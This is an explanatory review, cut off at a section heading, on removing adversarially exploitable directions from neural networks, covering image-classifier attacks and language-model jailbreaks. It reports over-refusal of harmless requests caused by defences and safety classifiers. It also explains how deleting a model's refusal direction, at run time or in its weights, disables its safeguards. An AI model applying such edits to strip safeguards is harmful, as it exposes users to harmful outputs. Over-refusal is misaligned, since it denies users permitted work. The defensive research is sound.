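# Can adversarially exploitable directions be removed without removing useful capability?

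## What is an exploitable direction, and what does it mean to remove one?

An exploitable direction is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal values along which an attacker can push the network into a wrong or unsafe output. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, which can be fooled by tiny changes to a picture. Researchers now also apply it to language models, whose safety training users can sometimes bypass with prompts. The obvious defence is to find such a direction and delete it. This removes no useful ability if the network uses the direction for nothing else, but it makes the network worse at any other task that needs the direction, such as telling cats from dogs or doing arithmetic.

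### Activations, features and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, called its activation and written h. In a language model, each layer produces one activation per token, which is a word or a piece of one. In Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries. It can be treated as a point, or vector, in a 4,096-dimensional space, so activations have lengths and angles between them.

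A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use, for example "this text is in French". Much of the work in this field assumes that features correspond to directions in activation space. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the assumption as

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where each v is the direction of one feature and each a is how strongly that feature is present. A later layer can read off a feature by taking the dot product v·h, that is, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If v has length one and stands at right angles to all the other feature directions, the reading is exactly a. If the directions overlap, as they must when a network stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition), other features leak into the reading.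 The assumption is only approximate, but it has decent support: researchers have found directions for language, for the state of a board game and for geographic location, and pushing an activation along such a direction changes the output in the expected way.

### How attacks use directions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier errs, although a person would still put it in the same class. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple explanation of why slight changes are enough, which had been a puzzle. Suppose a classifier scores an image x by the dot product w·x, where w is a list of weights. Adding a small change η to the image changes the score by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the score rises most when every pixel with a positive weight goes up by ε and every pixel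 with a negative weight goes down by ε. The score then rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With ε and m both at 0.01, the rise is 0.01 for an image of 100 pixels and 1 for an image of 10,000 pixels, because more pixels contribute to it. On a test with handwritten 3s and 7s, changes of this kind raised a plain linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

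Language models have a different weakness, which is that a prompt can get them to answer harmful requests their developers trained them to refuse. Such a prompt is called a jailbreak, and it may use role-play, translation or a string of characters found by automated search. The attacker changes only the text, but the text determines the activations, so a successful jailbreak must also change the activations. Anyone who has the model's weights can edit the activations directly, without a jailbreak prompt.

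### The arithmetic of removing and adding

Let u be a direction of length one. The component of an activation along u is the number u·h, and subtracting it gives the projection that most ablation studies use:

h' = h − (u·h)u

The component of the result along u is u·h − (u·h)(u·u), which is zero because u·u = 1. The edit leaves the part of h orthogonal to u unchanged. The size of the edit depends on the input, and an activation with no component along u does not change.

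Steering adds a chosen vector v instead, scaled by a number a:

h' = h + a·v

Here every input gets the same added vector, scaled by a. A positive a strengthens the feature and a negative a weakens it. The vector usually comes from contrasting examples. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, averages the difference between activations on answers that show a behaviour and activations on answers that show its opposite. The value of a means little by itself because activations are larger in some layers and models than in others, so Raj also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation at that layer. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, point out that an added vector may change nothing if it is too small and can produce nonsense if it is too large.

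Suppose the network also has a useful feature f, a direction of length one at an angle of 60 degrees to u. When the feature is fully present, h = f and its reading is f·h = 1. The component of f along u is cos 60° = 0.5, so removing u leaves f − 0.5u. The feature's reading is then f·(f − 0.5u) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, a loss of one quarter. In general, the fraction lost is the squared cosine of the angle between f and u.

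| Angle between f and u | Reading of f after removing u | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 | 0% |
| 80° | 0.97 | 3% |
| 60° | 0.75 | 25% |
| 30° | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0° | 0.00 | 100% |

In the same example, suppose an attacker adds b units of u to the activation. Before the removal, the reading of f is 1 + b/2, so an attacker who can reach b = −2 reduces it to zero. After the removal, the reading is 0.75 whatever b is. The defender accepts a fixed loss of 0.25 on every input, attacked or not, so that an attacker can no longer change the reading by adding u.

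Reducing the reading by a quarter doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy by a quarter, though. If the network picks whichever of two classes has the higher reading, the right class, now at 0.75, still beats a rival at 0.6 but loses to one at 0.8. A feature is unrecoverable only if it lies exactly along u. At 60 degrees, a later layer could restore the reading to 1 by multiplying it by 4/3, although this would also magnify whatever leaks in from other features.

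Deleting a direction u sets an activation's component along it to zero, which may be an unusual value. If ordinary harmless inputs have an average component of 3 along u, then an activation with 0 there is as unusual as one with 6. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after this kind of deletion. The remedy is to set the component to its average on harmless inputs, by adding (u·m)u to the projected activation, where m is the mean harmless activation. *Centered Ablation* (2026) addresses the same problem at a model's last layer, where plain deletion can either do too little or ruin the output. Some of the damage measured after removing a direction may therefore come from a badly chosen zero, and the network may never have needed the direction at all.

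### Directions that attacks strengthen, and safeguards that they weaken

So far we have assumed that the defender wants to remove u, which fits attacks that produce a bad output by strengthening a direction. For example, a pattern of pixels raises the evidence for the wrong class, or a role-play framing strengthens a component associated with fiction. Deleting the direction blocks that route, but it may also lower accuracy on normal data, since the direction may carry a non-robust feature, one that predicts the right label on normal data but can be reversed by a small change. In language models, suppressing a direction can also cause more refusals of harmless requests. When *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) tested steering against a role-play scenario direction, these refusals rose by 33.5 percentage points in a Llama model and by 87.4 points in a Gemma model.

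Other attacks weaken a direction that carries the safeguard itself. The best-known example is the refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) showed that deleting it largely stops chat models from refusing harmful requests. The direction is exploitable because refusal depends so heavily on it, but a defender who deleted it would disable the safeguard, just as an attacker would. The defender can instead reduce the model's dependence on it, for instance by training the model until other directions can also produce a refusal and suppressing this one is no longer enough. The defender can also strengthen the direction by steering, but that doesn't remove anything.

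Real attacks mix these cases, which is one reason it is easy to lose track of which one a study is about. He, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined seven jailbreak methods on five models in *JailbreakLens* and found that the prompts strengthen components that favour an affirmative answer and weaken components that favour refusal. Attacks on image classifiers can also do both, raising the score of the target class and lowering that of the true one. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), many of the features the method selected were less active under jailbreaks than under the plain harmful request, which points more towards weakening. Kumar and Ahuja doubt that any one account will cover all jailbreaks, since different strategies may strengthen or suppress different things. It therefore makes sense to consider each direction separately, together with how the attack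 pushes it.

### Editing the running model, editing the weights, and retraining

Added software can apply the projection while the model runs, subtracting the component along u at every layer and every token before the computation continues. Switching the software off restores the original model. The edit can also be conditional, acting only on inputs that look suspicious.

The same deletion can go into the weights. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and it does so through matrices of weights. Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream by

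W' = W − u(uᵀW)

and treat the constant terms in the same way, and no layer can write anything along u again. Arditi and colleagues show that the two edits are equivalent, so a measurement of what one costs holds for the other. They differ in who can undo them. As *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) observes, one is a hook on a running model and the other a persistent change to the weights. The changed weights travel with every copy of the file and affect every input, including the harmless ones.

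Retraining removes a direction in a looser sense, because nobody selects the direction and zeroes it. The developer changes what the model is rewarded for, so that relying on the exploitable direction no longer helps, and leaves the training process to find a substitute. The standard form is adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked inputs or activations paired with the correct answers. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the clean and attacked versions of each training image. Errors on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a network of the original size, errors on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so on this easy task robustness came without a loss of accuracy. The robustness was incomplete, though, and when the retrained network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

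Retraining lets the later layers adjust to the loss of a direction, whereas a fixed edit in the 60-degree example leaves them reading 0.75 where they used to read 1. Retraining is also the natural choice of the three for a safeguard direction, which must not be deleted. But it changes thousands of other things at the same time, so researchers can't easily attribute a change in ability to the loss of one particular direction.

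### Measuring the loss of ability

For an image classifier, the usual measure of useful capability is clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images that it labels correctly. Language models do too many things for one number to cover, so studies often use both MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), for example, uses MMLU to test factual knowledge and GSM8K to test multi-step arithmetic. Researchers run the changed and unchanged models on the same questions and report the difference in scores.

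A good result on one test is weak evidence about the others. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests within 3 percentage points, then froze them and ran GSM8K, where accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. The GSM8K sample had only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 individual settings showed a statistically significant drop, so the average is more reliable than any single result. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found little or no loss on MMLU and GSM8K from its interventions, but lower pass rates in coding and software tool use. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports changes typically below 5% on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, which is reassuring about knowledge but is little evidence about multi-step reasoning. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, address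 this problem with a suite of 15 measures, including maths, fluency, truthfulness and refusal.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs its own test because ordinary benchmarks miss it almost entirely. The usual test is XSTest, which, according to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), contains 250 harmless prompts that sound sensitive and 200 unsafe ones. "How do I kill a Python process?" is one of the harmless prompts. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences led to refusals on fewer than 1% of questions in standard science, maths and coding tests, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8.34 and 16.11 points. Results also depend on which over-refusal test is used. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found several models that refuse far more on XSTest than on OR-Bench, another set of borderline prompts.

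Refusals can also lower ability scores. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share p of the rest right, its score is (1 − r) × p. A fall from 80% to 60% could mean that the model now refuses a quarter of the questions and still gets 80% of the rest right, or that it refuses none and has become worse at the task. Adjusting when the model refuses may reverse the first kind of loss, but the second kind means that the intervention has disturbed something the model uses to do the task.

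Both kinds occur. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model from Meta, refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenario" subject, so its score of zero there doesn't measure what it knows. A larger example came in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had separate classifiers screening its prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, when an older Claude model answered the refused questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a similar gap for the successor, from 22.90% to 10.69% on SRE Bench, where fallback models had helped with 195 of 262 tasks. Dropping the refused questions would not recover p for either Claude model, because the classifiers did not pick them at random. A fair comparison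 scores the changed and unchanged models on questions that both attempted.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, offer the clearest case of the other kind, a real loss of ability. They strengthened one refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They had found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. At the stronger of their two main settings, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 36.0% on MMLU and from 82.5% to 35.6% on GSM8K. They searched the benchmark answers for refusals and found none. The model was giving wrong answers, and on MMLU it had drifted towards picking option C. This doesn't by itself prove that refusal and arithmetic share a feature, since a change that large may simply have produced activations the later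 layers could not use.

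## Do image classifiers need the features that attacks exploit?

An attack on an image classifier may exploit either an error, such as sensitivity to a pixel pattern unrelated to the classes, or a non-robust feature, which helps the network classify ordinary images. A defender could correct an error without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. Early explanations mostly attributed the classifiers' weakness to errors, such as overfitting to the training images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that much of the weakness comes from useful patterns. Later experiments found both kinds of attack, in proportions that depend on the size of the attack and how the attacker searches.

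### Useful and robustly useful features

Take a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, and write the label y as +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over images. In other words, f tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. The feature is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make to each image:

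E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ of zero or more.

For a linear feature f(x) = w·x, an attacker's change of length at most ε can lower y·f(x) by up to ε times the length of w. Suppose ε is 0.5 and two features each have a correlation of 0.4 with the label on unattacked images. If the first has weights of length 0.2, its worst-case correlation is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so it is robust. If the second has weights of length 2, its worst-case correlation is 0.4 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.6. Ordinary training doesn't favor either feature, because it rewards only the correlation on unattacked images. Adversarial training calculates the loss after the worst change, so it discourages use of the second feature.

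Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, the sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile one that predicts nothing can count as useful and non-robust. A defender could delete the fragile part of such a feature without losing any predictive power. So the definitions alone don't show whether removing non-robust features reduces useful capability, and the argument that it does depends on two experiments.

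### Training on images stripped to robust features

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network adversarially and recorded its activations just before the output layer for each training image. For each image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as x. They gave the adjusted image x's label. Whatever remained of the random starting image couldn't help predict that label, so the only features useful for predicting it should have been those the robust network used.

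They trained a new network on these images without attacks and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the activations of an ordinary network. The attack sizes in the table are lengths of the whole change to the image. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly across the image, moves each colour value by a little over 2 of its 255 steps.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, size 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, size 0.5 |
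|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images with the robust network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images with the ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.49% to 48.20%. The weakness therefore depends at least partly on the training data and isn't an inevitable result of ordinary training. Networks with a different architecture showed the same pattern, so the images weren't simply encoding the first network's weights.

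Clean accuracy fell by almost 10 points on the images with robust features, but it also fell by more than 7 points in the control, which kept the non-robust features. Most of the loss seems to come from rebuilding the images, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost by removing the non-robust features.

The robustness gained by stripping the data was also limited, far below that from adversarial training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested similar networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Accuracy was 18.93% against attacks of size 0.5, close to the original result, and 12.37% when the limit applied to each pixel separately, at 4/255.

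### Training on attacked images with the attacker's labels

The other experiment tested the fragile features by themselves. Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. The whole training set would look mislabelled to a person, since a photograph that still looked like a cat might now be labelled "deer". The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

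The new network learned something that helps it recognize real deer, which would not have happened if the attack had exploited only errors in the original network. When the wrong class was random for each image, the new network classified 63.3% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, against 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. Accuracy was 87.9% on a version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with its classes grouped into nine such as dogs, birds and insects.

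A harder version relabeled every class as the next one in the list, so all cats became "deer" and all deer became "dog". A network that learned from visible shapes would call real cats "deer" and get nearly every test image wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet groups. The networks relied more on the fragile features than on visible shapes, even though the shapes consistently pointed to another class.

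Two checks support this reading. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure but attacked an adversarially trained network, which should leave few fragile features to transfer. Accuracy under the fixed rule fell to 5.8%, and the new network mostly learned the visible shapes, giving the shifted label to 65.5% of the test images. They also tested the original result on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs. Accuracy there was 55% for the random version and 44% for the fixed rule, so overfitting to a familiar test set doesn't explain the result.

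The version with random labels is weaker evidence than its higher score suggests. A small attack can also shift a robust feature slightly towards the new label, and when the labels are otherwise random, a classifier can learn from even a slight shift. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.5% after training on the random version but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule version. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy under the fixed rule.

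Eric Wallace, in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the new network might be doing a kind of distillation, in which one model learns to copy another from its outputs. A network can learn a good deal from wrongly labelled images if the errors come consistently from a competent model. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that the new network couldn't have copied the first one's weights, since the effect appeared across different architectures. They argued that it must have learned features instead, as they had hypothesized. The reply is convincing as far as it goes, because copying useless sensitivities wouldn't help the new network classify clean photographs.

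Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, also found the effect in medical images. They ran the experiment on five datasets and got accuracy well above chance on all of them, including 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%. They used random labels, though, so some of that accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh found.

None of these figures measures how much accuracy a classifier would lose without its non-robust features. A useful feature can be redundant if robust features carry the same information. Ilyas and colleagues give a toy example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training relies on a fragile feature because nothing discourages it. Their experiments show that ordinary networks use such features and that the features work on new images, but not whether a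 network could do without them. The paper does cite Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), who found patterns that fool networks and are also essential to normal classification.

### Attacks that exploit errors

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that attacks can also succeed without exploiting any useful feature. He looked for image changes that fooled one CIFAR-10 network but not ten others trained on the same data from different random starts. If the networks share the useful features, a change that fools only one of them probably exploits something specific to that network. These attacks fooled their target 99.3% of the time, almost as often as ordinary attacks. They made a newly trained network give the intended wrong answer only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary attacks.

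Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment under the fixed rule. The table compares his results with those of Ilyas and colleagues. "Shifted labels" is how often the new network gave a clean test image the label its class had received in training, as a network using visible shapes would.

| Study | How the training images were changed | Accuracy on true labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
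|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Ordinary attack on an ordinary network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Ordinary attack on a robust network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran | Ordinary attack on an ordinary network | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran | Attack that fools only its target | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With his attacks, nothing useful passed to the new network. It learned the visible shapes and the wrong labels attached to them.

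Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features that would help a classifier. Each image is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule separates the black images from the white ones and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the weakness came entirely from fitting the wrong labels.

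Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found wrong labels in real datasets too, including CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They identified these labels as one cause of vulnerability, but found that removing them isn't enough to make a network robust. Real images evidently have other sources of vulnerability that the black and white squares lack.

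Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's result. They said they had claimed only that some attacks exploit useful features, so fixing errors will not make attacks disappear. They also pointed out that his attacks did not transfer to other networks, and that a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. This fits their view that attacks transfer because networks share useful features.

Their observation that networks trained under the fixed rule follow the fragile features more than the visible ones (43.7% against 16.2% above) is less secure than the rest of their reply. In Nakkiran's own run with ordinary attacks limited per pixel, the order was reversed, with 23.7% accuracy on true labels and 40.4% on shifted ones. The fragile features still carried information, since 23.7% is more than twice the rate for guessing, but which features a network follows more seems to depend on the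 attack and the training setup.

### How useful are the fragile features?

Li and colleagues question whether features are useful if they help only with labelled classification. They trained networks on images carrying an ordinary classifier's non-robust features, using three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked-image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with ordinary images.

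On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training.

That is a stricter standard than the one Ilyas and colleagues set, and an ordinary classifier may still lose accuracy without the features that fail it. Their failure does suggest that the need for a particular fragile feature comes partly from the training method. A network trained differently might never use that feature, but it would probably use other fragile features. When Li and colleagues extracted the fragile features of a contrastive network, a new contrastive network reached 60.02% accuracy with them, while an ordinary classifier reached only 18.71%.

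Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many fragile features are small pieces of meaningful patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose, and look like noise only when an attack isolates them. If so, deleting that texture feature would also weaken the network's ability to recognise a dog.

To test this, Springer and colleagues combined the two experiments. They trained a classifier on attacked images relabelled under a fixed rule, so that it had to rely on fragile features, and tested it on images reduced to their robust features. Fragile features unrelated to visible patterns would not help it classify those images. On nine groups of ImageNet classes, where guessing gives 11.1%, the classifier scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on images reduced using robust networks. That is more than half of the 38.3% it scored on normal images. On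 CIFAR-10 it scored only 11.1% to 14.3%, where guessing gives 10%. Springer and colleagues treat these scores as a lower bound, because the visible shapes were pulling the classifier towards wrong answers. Fragile and robust features do seem to overlap on the ImageNet groups, but the evidence from CIFAR-10 is weak.

Fragile features can also mislead a network when nobody is attacking it. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.00% of them, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.28%. When fine detail was blurred away, the ordinary network correctly classified 31.8% of the photographs in that second group, which suggests that the detail had been misleading it. Some improvement was to be expected whatever the cause, because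 the ordinary network had got every photograph in that group wrong, and almost any change will correct a few errors. Still, a network that ignored its fragile features would correct some of its errors as well as make new ones.

Mouton and colleagues found that discouraging networks from using non-robust features lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points on normal medical images, but usually raised it on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded ones. On one set of retinal scans, accuracy on degraded images rose from 27.72% to 60.90%. A hospital with varied equipment might therefore be better off with a classifier that relies less on these features, even if nobody attacks it.

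### Separating the two kinds of attack

If some attacks exploit errors and others exploit useful features, a defender needs to know how common each is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, developed a measure for this from the same observation that Nakkiran used, namely that networks trained alike tend to share features but not errors. For each attacked network, they trained four more from different random starts and averaged their outputs. They then calculated

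JSΔ = (distance between the average outputs for the original and attacked images) ÷ (typical distance between the average outputs for clean images of the two classes)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A value near 1 means the attack changed the other networks' outputs about as much as swapping in a real image of the target class would. A value near 0 means the attack hardly changed them, so it probably exploited an error in the attacked network.

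A separate test supports the measure. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to attacked CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary attacks still produced the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Attacks built with Nakkiran's method did so only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of the images attacked this way returned to their original label. The errors these attacks cause occupy narrow regions, and a slight shift can move the image out of them. Useful features survive such shifts because they would not otherwise help classify ordinary photographs.

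The measure would count a useful feature as an error if only one of the networks had learned it. Crawford and colleagues also expect a continuum between the two kinds, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. With a cut-off of 0.10, errors accounted for 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network when each pixel could change by 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The larger attacks were strong enough to alter the useful features.

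These shares describe only what a standard attack finds, and an attacker who searched for errors would still find many. Nakkiran's error-only attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time at 8/255, the size at which Crawford and colleagues found almost no such attacks. A standard attack follows whatever raises the target class's score fastest, which at that size is usually a useful feature.

The measure also helps to explain why training on images stripped to robust features gave so little protection. Crawford and colleagues trained a network on such images, and its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 2.0%, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks fell below the cut-off, so most exploited non-robust features that had come back. Crawford's team bases its explanation on work by Springer and colleagues. If robust features are built out of fragile ones, an image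 can't contain robust features without the fragile ones, and ordinary training can learn the fragile ones again. That would make it hard to remove them by cleaning the data.

### What a defender can remove for free

Errors are the part of the problem a defender should be able to fix without losing useful capability, and Crawford and colleagues tested a method that appears to do this. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that small changes to its weights don't raise its loss much, which smooths out the narrow spots where errors occur. Earlier work they cite found that it improves resistance to small attacks without lowering accuracy on clean images. The table shows its effect on CIFAR-10.

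| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, sharpness-aware | Share of errors, ordinary training | Share of errors, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The method more than halved the share of attacks that exploited errors at both the smallest perturbation size and 3/255. Accuracy under attack rose by 12.6 points at the smallest size but only 3.8 points at 3/255, and it did not improve at larger sizes. Fixing the errors would therefore prevent fewer attacks than the number that exploit them, because an attacker who can no longer use an error on a given image can often use a feature instead.

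The useful features stayed as fragile as before. The average change needed to alter them had a length of 0.38 with either kind of training. The average length was 1.61 in an adversarially trained network, about four times as long, so this network resisted the larger attacks. But its accuracy on clean images was 87.8%, compared with 94.1% for the ordinary network.

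## What happens to accuracy when those directions are taken out of an image classifier?

The relabelling experiments did not show whether a network could do without its fragile features. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) tested this more directly in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* by deleting directions that attacks use and measuring accuracy again. They found that the directions most open to attack were also the ones the network mainly used to classify images. Deleting some of them lowered accuracy and left the network open to attack along the others.

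### Sensitive directions in image space

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A direction in this space is a pattern that an attacker can add to any image. In one network that Jetley and colleagues studied, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes to a picture of a deer changed the prediction to "frog", and the same stripes also pushed other images towards "frog".

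Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) developed the underlying method in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. They made the smallest change needed to move an image to the decision boundary, the surface where two classes have equal scores, and measured how sharply that surface curves in each direction. It was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. The curved directions were largely the same across images, since the boundary near new images also curved along the directions found near 100 training images.

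Fawzi and colleagues then took the 200 most curved directions of a small CIFAR-10 network, about 6.5% of the total, and measured what fraction of an image change's length lies within them. The fraction was 0.25 for random noise, as expected by chance (the square root of 0.065), 0.64 for attacks, and only 0.10 for the difference between two photographs. The network therefore reacts strongly to patterns that make up little of the difference between photographs.

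Jetley and colleagues repeated the procedure for each class, averaging the curvature over many images. Moving along a direction of strong positive curvature pushed images into the class, and moving along one of strong negative curvature pushed them out. Flat directions had almost no effect. The researchers then reduced every image x to a chosen set of directions:

x' = QQᵀx

The columns of Q are the directions to keep, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The projection deletes everything else from the image. The researchers varied how many directions they kept, and which ones, to plot accuracy against the part of the image that the network still received.

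When Jetley and colleagues kept only the most curved directions, a fairly small number was often enough to determine most of the network's decisions. The flattest directions contributed much less. They then measured how much of the length of three kinds of attack fell within the same sets of directions. Plotted on a graph, these shares followed much the same curves as accuracy, so the sets of directions that were useful for classifying also contained a large part of the attacks.

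They also restricted an attack to one set of directions at a time. A small change to the image was enough to fool the classifier when those directions preserved enough of the image for a person to recognise the object, but otherwise the change had to be large. An attacker therefore can't avoid the useful directions without making a larger change to the image.

Training and test accuracy were nearly the same along the most sensitive directions and diverged only along less sensitive ones, so overfitting doesn't explain the pattern. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' argument that attacks exploit useful features. It is also compatible with Nakkiran's error-only attacks, because averaging over many images picks out shared directions and would probably miss a weakness specific to a few images.

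Nobody retrained the networks after the projection, so the test shows only what a finished network relies on. A network trained without those directions might have learned to classify using others.

### Shrinking the photographs

Jetley and colleagues also tried a practical form of removal on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They shrank 2,000 test photographs and enlarged them back to 227 pixels a side, which deletes fine detail. They computed attacks on the network without this resizing step, using DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change that alters a prediction. They then multiplied these attacks by up to ten. The fooling rate in the table is the share of images whose predicted class changed.

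| Shrunk to (pixels a side) | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, original attack | Attack × 2 | Attack × 5 | Attack × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (not shrunk) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

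Shrinking the images to 200 pixels lowers accuracy by less than 2 points and stops two thirds of the original attacks, but doubling the size of the attack brings the fooling rate back to 77.25%. The original attacks are easy to disrupt because DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can undo its effect. Shrinking the images to 100 pixels lowers accuracy by almost 10 points, and attacks enlarged tenfold still fool the classifier on 88.30% of them. Even these changes average only about 1.5% of the image's vector length, and Jetley and colleagues describe them as still largely imperceptible.

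Removing the directions therefore reduced accuracy, and those that remained were still exploitable. An attacker who knows about the shrinking step can compute new attacks within the directions that survive it, instead of enlarging old ones. Jetley and colleagues found that these new attacks were as effective as attacks on the original network. They argue that this must happen with any method that deletes some directions and leaves the network's response to the rest unchanged, because the network still uses the rest to classify.

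Some of the accuracy may have been lost simply because AlexNet was trained on sharp photographs and then tested on blurred ones. A network trained on blurred photographs might have lost less.

### Masking the neurons that attacks change most

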